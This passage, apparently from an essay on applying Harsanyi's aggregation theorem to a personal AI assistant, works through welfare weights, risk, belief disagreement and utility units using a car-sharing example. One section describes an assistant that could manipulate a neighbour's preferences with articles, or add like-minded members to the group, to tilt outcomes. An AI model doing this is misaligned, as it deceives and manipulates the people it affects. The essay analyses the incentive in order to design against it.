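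McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, examine how much of Harsanyi's conclusion holds without expected utility. They start from a single ranking of prospects, where a prospect is one person's chances of ending up better or worse off, and add three conditions. The ranking includes comparisons between people and need not obey any expected-utility axiom.

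- If everyone faces the same prospect in two lotteries, the lotteries are equally good.
- If a lottery guarantees that everyone ends up equally well off, society ranks it as the individual ranking does.
- Swapping people's places in one branch of a lottery makes no difference.

These conditions fully determine the social ranking, which ranks each lottery by averaging everyone's prospects into a single prospect and seeing where that prospect stands. In X, Ann's full day and Bob's empty one average to an even chance of each. The coin toss gives the same average, so it still ranks no higher than X. The third condition also treats the neighbours alike, which rules out an owner ratio above 1, and without expected utility it is harder to infer any weights from the assistant's choices. For rankings of this kind, McCarthy and colleagues show that a full Pareto principle essentially brings independence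 back. A designer who wants to keep that principle therefore gains little by abandoning expected utility.

### People who have not made up their minds

The completeness axiom requires Ann to be able to compare any two bets. A real owner may only be able to say that a morning with the car is worth between a 50 and a 70 percent chance of the full day. Her utility for Y is then a range from 0.5 to 0.7. If the owner ratio is 2 and Bob's utility for Y is still 0.7, then X scores 2 and Y scores between 1.7 and 2.1, so the assistant can't tell which is better.

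An assistant could hide this indecision by picking one number from the range. If it picks 0.5, it books the whole day for Ann and appears certain. The ordinary Pareto principle allows this. When people are undecided, it requires only that every utility function the assistant uses be a weighted sum of utilities its people find plausible, so the assistant may drop most of the combinations. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, add the condition that if nobody finds one lottery at least as good as another, the social ranking must not do so either. They prove that the assistant must then keep at least one weighted sum for every combination of plausible utilities. The weights may differ between combinations, so the result doesn't fix an owner ratio, but it gives the assistant a reason to ask Ann about the morning before booking.

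### Absolute rules

Some companies write rules for their assistants that no benefit can override. Ann's assistant, for example, might have the rule "never leak Bob's medical records, whatever the gain". A welfare weight can't express this rule, because the continuity axiom implies that every harm can be traded off against benefits.

Say the assistant can book Ann the morning for certain, or the full day through a website that has a small chance of leaking the records. The full day is worth 0.4 more to Ann. If a leak lowers Bob's welfare by 1,000 on the designer's common scale and the weights are equal, the assistant uses the website whenever the chance of a leak is below 1 in 2,500. If we raise the loss to a million, the threshold falls to 1 in 2.5 million. An assistant that follows the rule refuses at any chance above zero, and no finite loss reproduces that. A tester can lower the chance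 step by step and, if the assistant switches to the website, work out how large a loss it assigns to a leak. If the assistant never switches, it may have an absolute rule or just assign a very large but finite loss, and no finite number of tests can distinguish them.

Defenders of continuity can reply that, taken literally, such a rule would stop the assistant from working at all, because every email it sends has some tiny chance of exposing something about Bob. In practice a designer will ban risks above a threshold, say 1 in 1,000, but then the verdict depends on how the work is divided into tasks. Two errands that each carry a risk of 0.6 in 1,000 pass separately, but fail as one job because their combined risk is nearly 1.2 in 1,000.

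A form of the sum survives without continuity. McCarthy and colleagues allow some states of welfare to be infinitely better than others, and replace each person's single utility with a list of numbers. For Bob the list could be a pair, with leaks first and ordinary utility second. The assistant adds up the pairs across people and compares the first totals, then the second totals only if the first are equal. McCarthy and colleagues also describe a ranking in which avoiding the worst state always comes first for each individual. For outcomes without risk, the social ranking therefore depends on the welfare of the worst-off person, then on that of the next worst-off if there is a tie, and so on. This ranking has the same additive structure, though it looks nothing like utilitarianism.

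Even the pair doesn't capture "never do this to others", because it permits the assistant to leak one person's records to stop a hacker from leaking two people's. A rule about the assistant's own conduct forbids this, but it makes the ranking depend on who does the leaking, and the people whose records leak may not care who did it. So the rule can break Pareto indifference as well as continuity. A designer who wants such a rule should apply it before any weighing, and should not expect to explain the assistant's refusals by the weights.

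### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's lotteries have fixed probabilities, like those of a fair coin. Most of an assistant's decisions depend on uncertain facts, such as the weather, the traffic or whether a seller is honest, and Ann and Bob can disagree about how likely these are. In the standard theory, which the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, a person ranks prospects such as "the beach if it's dry, the museum if it rains" without being given probabilities. If the ranking obeys Savage's axioms, the person acts as if maximising expected utility with probabilities of their own.

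In 1995 the economist Philippe Mongin proved that the aggregation theorem then collapses. Suppose Ann, Bob and the assistant all satisfy Savage's axioms, the assistant satisfies the Pareto principle, and the neighbours agree about at least one pair of prospects. If Ann and Bob have different utilities, they must have identical probabilities. Mongin and Pivato sketch the reason. Let x be the outcome if it rains and y the outcome if it stays dry. Ann gives rain the probability $p_A$, Bob $p_B$ and the assistant $q$. The argument that produced the weighted sum now requires, up to a constant,

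$$q\,U(x) + (1-q)\,U(y) = w_A\big[p_A u_A(x) + (1-p_A)u_A(y)\big] + w_B\big[p_B u_B(x) + (1-p_B)u_B(y)\big].$$

If only x, the outcome if it rains, changes, the two sides change together only if U weighs Ann against Bob in the ratio $w_A p_A$ to $w_B p_B$. If only y changes, the ratio must be $w_A(1-p_A)$ to $w_B(1-p_B)$. U has a single ratio, so these must be equal, which happens only if $p_A = p_B$ or one neighbour's weight is zero.

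Under the theorem, the designer must choose which premise to give up, and many writers blame the Pareto principle. Suppose someone offers Ann and Bob a deal. If it rains on Saturday, Ann gains 30 and Bob loses 70. If it stays dry, Bob gains 30 and Ann loses 70. Ann is 80 percent sure of rain and Bob is 80 percent sure of a dry day, so each expects to gain 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10. Both want the assistant to accept, so the Pareto principle requires it to. But with equal weights, they lose 40 in total whatever the weather. The payoffs come from an example about two politicians in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025), which uses it to make a related point.

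Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this kind of agreement spurious, because Ann and Bob disagree about both what they want and what will happen, and the two disagreements cancel out. He argues that a preference alone is never a sufficient reason for someone deciding on people's behalf, so a shared preference is binding only when people also share their reasons for it. An assistant that follows this advice has to find out why Ann and Bob both say yes, which it can't learn from records of their choices. Spurious agreement is unreliable but not always wrong. In Mongin and Pivato's own table, two people also agree for opposite reasons, but their gains add up to 10 whatever happens, so an assistant that weights them equally would accept without relying on their agreement.

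Researchers have recently tried to avoid the impossibility by letting each person hold a range of probabilities. The assistant can then give everyone a positive weight as long as at least one probability lies in everybody's range. But in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, Nakamura (2026) lets people find some probabilities more plausible than others, and proves that somebody's weight must then be zero unless there is a probability that everyone finds most plausible. If Ann's single best guess for rain is 60 percent and Bob's is 61, the impossibility returns, even if each finds the other's figure reasonable.

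Kurata and Nakamura (2025) consider an assistant that must also respect people who withhold judgement. If nobody finds one option at least as good as another, the assistant must not either. This condition causes trouble even when people share the same range of beliefs. Suppose both neighbours think the chance of rain lies anywhere from 20 to 80 percent. Neither can say that refusing the deal above is at least as good as accepting it, since each can point to a probability that favours accepting. The assistant therefore can't say so either, although the deal loses 40 in total at every probability. For this reason, Kurata and Nakamura apply the condition only where people's tastes don't conflict. It still rules out some choices there. Suppose rain would bring both neighbours 30 and a dry day would cost both 70, so accepting makes sense only if rain is at least 70 percent likely. Ann's range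 is 60 to 80 percent and Bob's is 20 to 30. An assistant that adopted Ann's most hopeful figure, 80 percent, would accept, but the condition forbids this because neither neighbour finds accepting at least as good as refusing. For every pairing of a figure Ann finds plausible with one Bob finds plausible, the assistant has to keep at least one probability between the two.

### Should the assistant use its own estimates?

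A commenter under the LessWrong post replied that none of this matters much for a capable AI, which could estimate probabilities better than anyone it serves. The Pareto principle could refer to what people would want if they knew what the AI knows. On this view, the assistant uses only its own probabilities, and Harsanyi's theorem still applies.

An example from Mongin and Pivato supports the reply. In 2004 Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed applying the Pareto principle only to prospects on whose probabilities everyone agrees. The assistant then has to use a weighted sum of people's utilities and a weighted average of their probabilities. Suppose the shared car is in one of three garages. Ann and Bob both start with a 49 percent chance for the north garage, 2 percent for the middle and 49 percent for the south. Ann then learns that the car isn't in the south garage,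 and Bob learns that it isn't in the north. Each is now 96 percent sure that it isn't in the middle. They want the same thing and agree on these odds, so under the restricted principle the assistant should search the north and south garages. But an assistant that has read both neighbours' messages knows that the car is in the middle garage. The average of their beliefs gives that garage only a 4 percent chance.

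This argument is strong where the assistant has pooled evidence and a good record of forecasting. It is weaker for questions without such a record, such as whether Ann's new business will succeed. If the assistant overrules two people who agree on such a question, it is relying on its own guess. Mongin and Pivato report a further objection, by Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse, that an outcome in one description is a gamble in a more detailed one. "Ann has the car in the morning" looks like an outcome, but the utility of 0.6 she gives it depends on how likely she thinks rain is before noon. Even if the assistant replaces her forecast for Saturday with its own, her forecast may still affect the utility it uses. To remove that effect, the assistant would have to ask separately about having the car on a wet morning and on a dry one, and then about whatever those outcomes depend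 on.

### Weights that follow the evidence

Critch and Russell instead let each person keep their own beliefs. They ask which policies are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for one person without being worse for another, with each person's outcome judged by that person's own beliefs. They drop the assumption that the assistant has a single utility function for all circumstances. The assistant starts with an initial weight for each person and, after each observation, multiplies that weight by the probability the person had assigned to that observation. It also uses each person's own beliefs to estimate how good an action is for them.

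Suppose the owner ratio of Ann's weight to Bob's is 2 to 1. Ann gave rain on Friday a probability of 0.2 and Bob gave it 0.8. If it rains, Ann's weight becomes 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 and Bob's becomes 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, a ratio of 1 to 2. If it stays dry, the weights are 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 and 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, a ratio of 8 to 1. By Mongin's theorem, a single utility function cannot combine these two ratios.

| | Before Friday (2 to 1) | After rain (1 to 2) | After a dry day (8 to 1) |
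|---|---|---|---|
| X: Ann has the car | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Y: they split the day | 1.9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Z: Bob has the car | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The assistant books the car for Ann (X) if Friday is dry. If it rains, Y and Z tie, and we assume the assistant picks Y, which splits the day. Ann thinks a dry Friday has probability 0.8, so she expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92. Bob thinks rain has probability 0.8, so he expects 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. An assistant that ignores Friday's weather can also give Ann 0.92 by choosing X with probability 0.8 and Y otherwise, but Bob then expects only 0.14.

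The proof treats the starting weights as the probabilities of a biased coin. The coin decides whether the world works as Ann believes or as Bob believes, and the utility at stake is that person's. A policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it is the best policy for this imaginary problem, for some choice of weights. An agent solving the problem would treat each observation as evidence about how the coin landed, so the weights change by ordinary Bayesian updating. If Ann and Bob have the same beliefs, both weights change by the same factor, so their ratio stays constant and the result reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

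This shifting is different from the shifting that harmed both neighbours in the garage example, where the designer changed the weights depending on whether the decision was about the paint or the roof. Here the starting weights and the updating rule are set before anything happens, and no other policy looks better to both neighbours at that point. In effect the assistant settles a bet. Critch and Russell give the example of a cake of unknown colour. Alice is 90 percent sure it is red and Bob is 90 percent sure it is green. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half at 20. If Alice gets the cake when it is red and Bob gets it when it is green, each expects 27, compared with 20 from sharing, and no fixed weights give both of them 27.

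The bet, though, produces a total of 30 whatever colour the cake is, and sharing would have produced 40. If red and green are equally likely, each person's real expectation from the bet is 15. This is the spurious agreement that Mongin rejects, but Critch and Russell's agent would accept the weather deal that leaves the neighbours 40 worse off. The choice between the two approaches depends on the source of the assistant's authority. If people must consent before a shared system can exist, it has to look good to each of them by their own beliefs. Critch and Russell are concerned with cases like this, such as rival nations that might otherwise race to build separate military systems. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, adds the example of a couple who buy a domestic robot together.

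Bob, by contrast, never agreed to Ann's assistant or to a bet, and he may never have told it his forecast. The penalty for bad forecasts can also grow fast. If five events happen in a row that Ann gave 0.8 and Bob gave 0.2, each multiplies the owner ratio by 4. A ratio of 2 becomes 2,048, and Bob's interests hardly count because of five bad weather forecasts. When an assistant serves an owner but affects other people, it is better to keep the weights fixed and use the assistant's best estimates, at least where those estimates have a good record. An assistant with two joint owners could offer them the bet, as long as it shows them how much weight each could lose in total.

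### An assistant that changes the people it serves

The theorem covers a fixed list of people with fixed preferences. The LessWrong post acknowledges that an AI that aggregates the preferences of a changing population gains an incentive to create, destroy or modify people to raise the total. Destroying people is far removed from booking cars, but any assistant that sends messages could do milder versions of these things.

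With equal weights, the assistant would split the day, which scores 1.3 against 1 for X. It could first send Bob a month of articles about the pleasures of staying at home. If these raise his utility for X from 0 to 0.5 and change nothing else, X scores 1.5 and the assistant books the car for Ann all day. Bob doesn't object, but he gets the worst option by his original preferences. The designer can block this by having the assistant score its plans by the preferences people had before it acted. Sending the articles then wouldn't help, since X would still score 1. But people also change their minds for their own reasons. If Bob sells his fishing rod and now prefers to stay in, an assistant that keeps using his old preferences will go on reserving afternoons he doesn't want. A workable rule is to update on changes the assistant didn't cause and ignore those it did, though an assistant that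 talks to Bob every day will find it hard to tell them apart.

The list of people can be manipulated in the same way. If Ann's assistant can invite a third neighbour, Carol, into the car-sharing group, and Carol wants whatever Ann wants, X scores 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 and Y scores 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.9. Adding Carol has the same effect as doubling Ann's weight, even though every individual weight stays at 1. Commenters under the LessWrong post raised the same problem with counting everyone alive when a powerful AI starts work, since that rule rewards people for having like-minded children or killing their opponents. One commenter suggested reducing the weight of anyone who games the count, but admitted they didn't know how to define gaming it.

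Varying the list also makes the zero point of each person's utility matter. With a fixed list, adding 1 to all of Carol's utilities changes none of the assistant's choices. Once the assistant can decide whether Carol is on the list, the same change makes including her worth 1 more. The theorem doesn't set a zero point, so it can't settle whether including her is a gain. McCarthy and colleagues extend their own theorem to populations of different sizes, but they have to add nonexistence to the individual ranking, alongside the states of people who exist.

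In most cases, an everyday assistant only needs to list everyone whom any of its options would affect, then score every option for that whole list. For example, if it is choosing which of two strangers to buy a used car from, it should count both sellers under both options, including the one who makes no sale.

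## Why preferences alone do not fix the weights

Suppose the designer has settled who is on the list, and everyone on it, including the assistant, ranks lotteries by expected utility. Knowing all of these rankings might still not be enough to work out the welfare weights. Sometimes people's tastes overlap, so weight can move from one person to another without changing any choice. Asking about a wider range of outcomes can resolve this. But the scale of each person's utility is also arbitrary, and no question about anyone's bets will change that.

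### When tastes overlap

Ann and her imaginary twin agreed about everything, so the assistant's choices fix only the sum of their weights. That was the extreme case, and overlap between preferences can be harder to spot. Suppose Carol joins the car-sharing group, but this time she never drives and is fond of both neighbours. Her utility for any outcome is the average of theirs. The three sets of weights below then describe the same assistant.

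| Ann's weight | Bob's weight | Carol's weight | Ann's weight divided by Bob's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 1.67 |

Half of Carol's weight goes to Ann's utility and half to Bob's, so in every row Ann's utility has a total multiplier of 2 and Bob's has a total multiplier of 1. The assistant's choices fix only those two totals. Nobody can tell from the choices whether the assistant serves Carol, ignores her or works against her, or whether the owner ratio is 2 or 3.

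The weights are unique exactly when the utilities are affinely independent, meaning that nobody's utility equals a weighted sum of the other people's plus a constant (Fleurbaey and Mongin 2015, *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*). For VNM utilities, this is equivalent to Independent Prospects, which requires that each person prefer some lottery to another while everyone else is indifferent between the two. Carol fails this condition because she is indifferent whenever Ann and Bob both are. With Carol included, Ann fails it too, because she is indifferent whenever Bob and Carol both are.

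The remedy is to add outcomes until each person has a stake in something that affects nobody else. Suppose the assistant can also renew Carol's parking permit, which matters only to her. If her weight is 1, the assistant renews the permit. If her weight is 0, it has no reason to, and if her weight is −1, it deliberately lets the permit lapse. The three rows therefore describe the same assistant only when the permit is left out. Fleurbaey and Mongin point out that private goods usually meet this condition of separate stakes if people care only about their own share, since throwing away one person's share changes nobody else's utility. For a public good, it is harder to meet. If the only question is how warm to keep a hallway that all three share, the condition depends on their tastes being different enough.

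Fixing the weights of n people also requires at least n + 1 outcomes. A utility function on three outcomes has only three values, and the constant in the weighted sum must be determined along with the weights, so X, Y and Z can fix the weights of at most two people. An auditor who tests a family's assistant on only a few options will often find several sets of weights that fit equally well.

### Equal weights on three different scales

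With only Ann and Bob on the list, the weights are unique once we write down a utility function for each of them, but they change if we write down different functions. Every row of the next table uses weights of 1 and 1 and represents both neighbours' preferences correctly.

| Scale | X | Y | Z | The assistant's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original numbers | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 | 0 + 1 = 1 | Y, split the day |
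| Bob's numbers times 3 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.6 + 2.1 = 2.7 | 0 + 3 = 3 | Z, Bob all day |
| Ann's numbers times 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 1.2 + 0.7 = 1.9 | 0 + 1 = 1 | X, Ann all day |

If we keep Bob's original numbers and multiply Ann's by r, the assistant picks Z when r is below 0.5, Y when r is between 0.5 and 1.75, and X when r is higher. So writing "weigh everyone equally" in a specification does not rule out any of the three bookings. The instruction needs a common unit, such as setting each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1, and the choice of unit needs its own justification.

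Utilities, like other measurements, have numerical values only relative to a scale. The mass of a bag of flour is 2 on the kilogram scale and 2,000 on the gram scale, and neither number is the mass itself. *Ethics without numbers* (Nebel 2023) makes the same point about how well off a person is. A welfare weight therefore has a unit too. Karni and Weymark note that if people's utilities are in different units, each weight must carry the inverse of that person's unit before the products can be added. Ann's and Bob's weights then cannot be directly compared, just as a price per kilo cannot be directly compared with a price per litre.

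Nebel also discusses the economist Amartya Sen's remark that when all the utilities double, everyone may be twice as well off or the unit may have halved. The numbers are the same in either case. Suppose Bob breaks his leg, and every hour with the car now matters three times as much to him. If the assistant asks him only about X, Y and Z, he still swaps Y for a gamble with a 70 percent chance of Z, and his column in the table does not change.

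Some statements about weights stay true under any change of scale. One kind is an exchange rate between two particular gains. On the original numbers, an assistant with an owner ratio of 2 is indifferent between giving Bob a full day's driving for certain and giving Ann a full day with a 50 percent chance, other things being the same. Comparisons between two ratios also stay true, as Mori (2026) explains in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*. Suppose an update moves the owner ratio from 1 to 2 on the original numbers. If we triple Bob's numbers and divide his weight by three to match, the same update moves the ratio from 3 to 6. The ratio doubles on either scale, so the designer can establish that the new version favours Ann more than the old one did. But whether either version favours her over Bob has no answer without a common unit.

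### Preferences that already include other people

Suppose the designer has found a common unit. There is still a difference between the weight on a person's preferences and the weight on their well-being, because people care about each other. Let a be Ann's well-being and b be Bob's, and suppose that Ann's utility is a + 0.5b while Bob cares only about himself. An owner ratio of 2 then gives

$$2(a + 0.5\,b) + b = 2a + 2b,$$

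which counts the two neighbours' well-being equally. An owner ratio of 1, which sounds even-handed, gives a + 1.5b and so favours Bob. Even an assistant that ignored Bob's preferences and served Ann's alone would count his well-being at half of hers.

Resentment has the opposite effect. If Ann's utility is a − 0.5b, an owner ratio of 2 gives Bob's well-being zero weight, and any higher ratio gives it negative weight, so the assistant works against him. The assistant still satisfies strong Pareto, because that condition concerns preferences and both people's preferences get positive weight.

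So far, Ann's utilities for the car have reflected only her own Saturday. The table below shows what the same numbers would mean if she cared about Bob's well-being half as much as her own.

| Option | Ann's utility | Bob's well-being | Ann's own well-being on this reading | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 − 0.35 = 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0.5 |

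If Ann thinks only of herself, equal weights on well-being split the day. If she cares about Bob, her utilities already account for his disappointment, so they must understate her own stake in the car. Equal weights on well-being then give her the car, as an owner ratio of 2 does.

Ann's bets on X, Y and Z fit both readings because switching between these options always changes both neighbours' Saturdays. Mori shows that when the possible outcomes are this sparse, the part of a person's utility that concerns their own life is not unique, and two candidates for it can even rank that person's own outcomes in different orders. The friend's second car would help because the assistant could then ask Ann about bets that leave Bob's Saturday unchanged.

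It is also open to question whether Ann's concern for Bob should count at all. Mori cites the economist Paul Milgrom's objection that this counts Bob twice, once in his own utility and once in hers. Counting her concern can also give Ann a say in matters that are none of her business. Suppose the assistant is arranging Bob's afternoon. Fishing is worth 1 to Bob but −0.6 to Ann, who disapproves of it. With an owner ratio of 2, fishing scores 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2, so the assistant arranges something else.

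Mori instead proposes individual sovereignty, which requires the social ranking to agree with a person's preferences whenever two lotteries differ only in what happens to that person. Mori assumes that each person's preferences split into a part about their own outcome and a part about everyone else's. Given the VNM axioms, the social ranking then satisfies sovereignty exactly when its utility function is a positively weighted sum of the parts about people's own outcomes. If Bob goes fishing, Ann's feelings about him can affect the assistant only through the choice of weights.

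But sovereignty can conflict with the Pareto conditions. Suppose Ann's utility is again a + 0.5b, and the designer weights her well-being at 1 and Bob's at 0.3. The assistant could arrange a swap that lowers Ann's well-being by 4 and raises Bob's by 10. Ann's utility would rise by −4 + 5 = 1 and Bob's by 10, but the assistant scores the swap at −4 + 3 = −1 and refuses, because it gives Bob's well-being less weight than Ann does.

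The same conflict can arise when the weights come from people's own attitudes. In an example of Mori's, applied here to our three, Ann counts everyone's well-being as much as her own. Bob and Carol count Ann's as much as their own, but each other's only an eighth as much. Mori takes the geometric mean of the three weights placed on each person, which gives 1 for Ann and a half each for Bob and Carol. If a change lowers Ann's well-being by 17 and raises Bob's and Carol's by 16 each, Ann's utility rises by 15 and the others' by 1 each. All three therefore want the change, but the weighted sum of well-being changes by −17 + 8 + 8 = −1.

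Keeping the Pareto conditions also has a drawback. Mori reports a 2026 result by Eden and Piacquadio for a model in which each person cares about their own consumption and about everyone's. If the social ranking rises with each person's full utility, it depends almost entirely on the part of utility that concerns everyone's consumption. A designer therefore has to choose between honouring unanimous wishes and leaving people in charge of their own affairs. Leaving them in charge looks like the better default for a personal assistant, because Ann can always tell her assistant to make a sacrifice on her behalf, but Bob can't tell it to ignore her opinion of fishing.

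### Utility and welfare

The argument so far has treated VNM utility, at least for people who care only about themselves, as a measure of well-being. Harsanyi did the same, and took the theorem as a defence of utilitarianism. Sen objected in the 1970s, and in 1986 called the theorem "primarily a representation theorem". In his view, it gave a way to write down a ranking but left open whether the numbers in the sum measured anybody's welfare. According to Mongin (1994), Sen wanted a derivation in which people's utilities have a meaning of their own and the weights stay the same when those utilities change. John Weymark formalized the objection in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991).

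Suppose each person's true well-being is the square of their utility, so that Ann's is 1, 0.36 and 0 under X, Y and Z, and Bob's is 0, 0.49 and 1. The assistant with equal weights still picks Y, although total well-being is 0.85 under Y and 1 under X or Z. On this measure, it is maximising the sum of the square roots of people's well-being, which gives extra importance to whoever has less. The same assistant is utilitarian on one measure of well-being and favours the worse off on the other, and neither its choices nor Ann's and Bob's can show which measure is correct.

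Harsanyi had dismissed the objection in 1977, describing Sen's proposal as an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation" in which people would act as utilitarians while refusing to use the word. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves suggests that Harsanyi may have assumed that a quantity is meaningful only if some procedure measures it, and choices between bets provide such a procedure for utility. Sen was willing to rely on introspection to judge the size of a gain in welfare. Greaves rejects both positions and argues that, before decision theory, the word "well-being" did not refer to one exact numerical measure. On that view, there was no independent quantity for Harsanyi to confuse with VNM utility, and using VNM utility was a legitimate way to make a vague word precise.

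Greaves has a point about the history of the word, but the dispute still matters to someone building an assistant. Ann's 0.6 for the morning may mean that a morning gives her 60 percent of the benefit of a full day, or that it gives her half the benefit and she dislikes gambling. An assistant that treats the two cases alike will count people's caution as extra benefit. Greaves also accepts a separate objection that Harsanyi established only a *weighted* sum, even if VNM utility does measure each person's well-being.

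Fleurbaey and Mongin answer Sen without redefining anything. They imagine a utilitarian who already has well-being numbers for everyone, in a common unit, and ranks riskless outcomes by the sum of these numbers. They then suppose that this ranking extends to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions, which are the VNM axioms and Pareto indifference. These assumptions limit what the well-being numbers can be.

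We can see why by changing Bob's utility for Y to 0.8. If well-being is the square of VNM utility, X, Y and Z each have a total well-being of 1 (for Y, 0.36 + 0.64), so a utilitarian ranks them equally. But by Harsanyi's theorem, a weighted sum of the unsquared utilities must give the same ranking. X and Z tie only if Ann and Bob have the same weight, and with equal positive weights Y scores 1.4 times as high as X. All three can tie only if both weights are zero. Fleurbaey and Mongin prove in general, for outcomes that vary continuously, such as divisions of goods, that well-being must be a VNM utility, up to the choice of unit and zero point. Any assistant that meets the theorem's conditions then maximises a weighted sum of people's well-being.

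One way to resist Harsanyi's argument is to say that a utilitarian needn't meet his conditions when risk is involved, though Harsanyi himself could hardly have said this. The other is to reject the conditions for everyone, as Peter Diamond's coin-toss example suggests. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) also considers an earlier defence of Harsanyi by the philosophers John Broome and Mathias Risse. He grants that they noticed a feature of expected utility theory that the original critique missed, but finds their proposal inadequate as a normative argument.

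Fleurbaey and Mongin's proof helps a designer less than it helps a utilitarian. They acknowledge that the weights may still be unequal, and call this a weakness from the utilitarian point of view. They also start from well-being numbers that can be added across people, and a designer who had such numbers for Ann and Bob would already have a common unit.

### Whether the theorem needs comparisons between people

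An assistant that adds Ann's weighted utility to Bob's trades one against the other, which looks like comparing how much each of them gains, but none of the theorem's assumptions mentions such a comparison. *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (2022), also by Nebel, distinguishes the ways philosophers have explained this. Some think the assumptions implicitly contain comparisons, and others think comparisons are a surprising consequence of them. Nebel defends Harsanyi's own opinion that the theorem neither requires nor implies any such comparison.

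Broome holds that ethical judgements help to fix the measure of benefit. When we decide that a benefit to Ann counts for more than a benefit to Bob, we are also deciding that it is the larger benefit. Karni and Weymark describe a related approach in economics, in which comparisons between people are inferred from the weights in a social observer's choices. They object that those weights depend on which utility functions we started from. Broome's position also has an awkward result for assistants. If an owner ratio of 2 simply means that Ann's benefits are twice as large, no assistant favours its owner. It only counts her gains as larger, so the question of whether the favouritism is justified can't arise.

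Nebel treats the weights as constants with units, like those in the laws of physics. Similarly, a taxi meter that charges two euros per kilometre and fifty cents per minute adds distance and time together. A kilometre then costs as much as four minutes, but that doesn't make a kilometre longer than a minute. On this view, a designer can choose weights for Ann and Bob without deciding which of them gains more. But the designer can't ask for equal weights, just as a taxi company can't charge equally for distance and time, so the exchange rate has to be set on some basis other than equal treatment.

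### Reading the unit from the assistant's choices

This section has so far assumed that the assistant ranks lotteries by expected utility. In *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Mononen drops that assumption for the social ranking and finds that the units of people's utilities become observable. The rule uses a range of sets of weights instead of a single set, and the weights in each set add up to 1. It scores a lottery by applying each set to people's expected utilities and keeping the lowest result. For example, the range could run from a third for Ann and two thirds for Bob to the reverse. The lowest score then always comes from the set that gives two thirds to whoever has the lower expected utility.

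On the original numbers, X and Z then score 1/3 each, and a fair coin toss between them gives each neighbour an expected 0.5 and scores 0.5. The score rises as the chance of X increases to 50 percent and falls after that, because Bob replaces Ann as the worse off. Now suppose the assistant uses a scale on which Bob's utilities are one and a half times as large. Ann's expected utility then equals his when the chance of X is 60 percent, so the best coin for the assistant gives X that chance. A tester can tell the two versions apart by asking which coin the assistant likes best. An assistant with a single set of weights has no uniquely best coin, because either X or Z is best or every coin ties.

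The zero points of the two scales are also unknown, so the tester needs more than one favourite coin. Mixtures of X and Y provide a second point where the assistant switches. On the original numbers, the best of these mixtures has a 1 in 11 chance of X. The two points determine both the unit and the zero point of Bob's scale relative to Ann's, and the tester can then work out the weights at each end of the range.

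Mononen proves that this works in general if the range of weights is wide enough in every direction. The equivalent condition on choices is that any transfer of utility from one person to another changes the social score in some situations. For rules that blend the ordinary average with the utility of the worst-off person, choices fail to reveal the units only when the worst-off person gets no extra weight. Mononen therefore calls Harsanyi's case a knife-edge. This is mathematically correct, but a rule close to Harsanyi's case would be very hard to test. If the blend puts 1 percent of the weight on the worst-off person and 99 percent on the average, the fair coin beats X by 0.5 to 0.495, and small inconsistencies in the assistant's answers would hide the difference.

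Mononen's axioms keep the independence axiom only for lotteries that involve no trade-off between people, so they give up expected utility in every decision where people's interests conflict. Since the assistant prefers a coin toss to X and to Z, it again needs a reason to stop after one toss. Its owner ratio also varies. In the example, it is 2 when Ann is behind and 0.5 when she is ahead.

Mononen's rule still satisfies the Pareto principle. It depends only on each person's expected utility, so a lottery that is better for everyone always scores higher. The earlier penalty for gaps between the neighbours violated the principle because it applied to each outcome separately.

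The result is more useful to an auditor than to a designer, who has to choose a unit for comparing people's gains before the tests can find it. The tests show which gains to Ann and Bob the assistant treats as equal, and they would show this just as clearly if the unit were absurd.

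## Putting different people's utilities on one scale

To compare Ann's gains with Bob's, a designer has to pick a change that counts as the same size for both of them. Their bets then determine the size of every other change. Caradonna and Raines (2026) make this idea exact in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*. Several people's utilities share a unit if some standard change, which can be described without mentioning anyone's preferences, raises each person's utility by the same amount. On the original numbers for the car, one such change moves 20 percentage points of probability onto Y, taking 9 from X and 11 from Z. Ann and Bob each gain 0.03. If we double Bob's numbers, this change no longer gives them equal gains, but taking 8 points from X and 12 from Z does, and each gains 0.04. The designer needs a reason to choose between the two units.

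### From worst to best

The best-known method assigns 0 to each person's worst option and 1 to their best, then adds up the results. Economists call this rule relative utilitarianism. It treats the step from worst to best as the same size for everyone. The original table for the car already uses this scale, so the assistant splits the day. A gain of 0.01 is equivalent to one percentage point more chance of a person's best option instead of their worst, and the assistant counts a gain of 0.01 for Ann the same as a gain of 0.01 for Bob.

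Dhillon and Mertens (1999) proved that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies a weakened set of Arrow's axioms. Arrow's independence condition makes the social ranking of two options depend only on how people rank those two. The ranking therefore can't reflect how strong their preferences are, because the evidence that Ann strongly prefers X to Y comes from how she compares them with other options.

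Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, explain the narrower condition that replaces it and give a simpler proof. Their proof uses three axioms about the rate at which a planner trades one person's chance of getting their best option against another's.

- Separability: the rate between Ann and Bob depends only on their own preferences. The planner can't give Bob extra weight because his tastes are unusual in the group.
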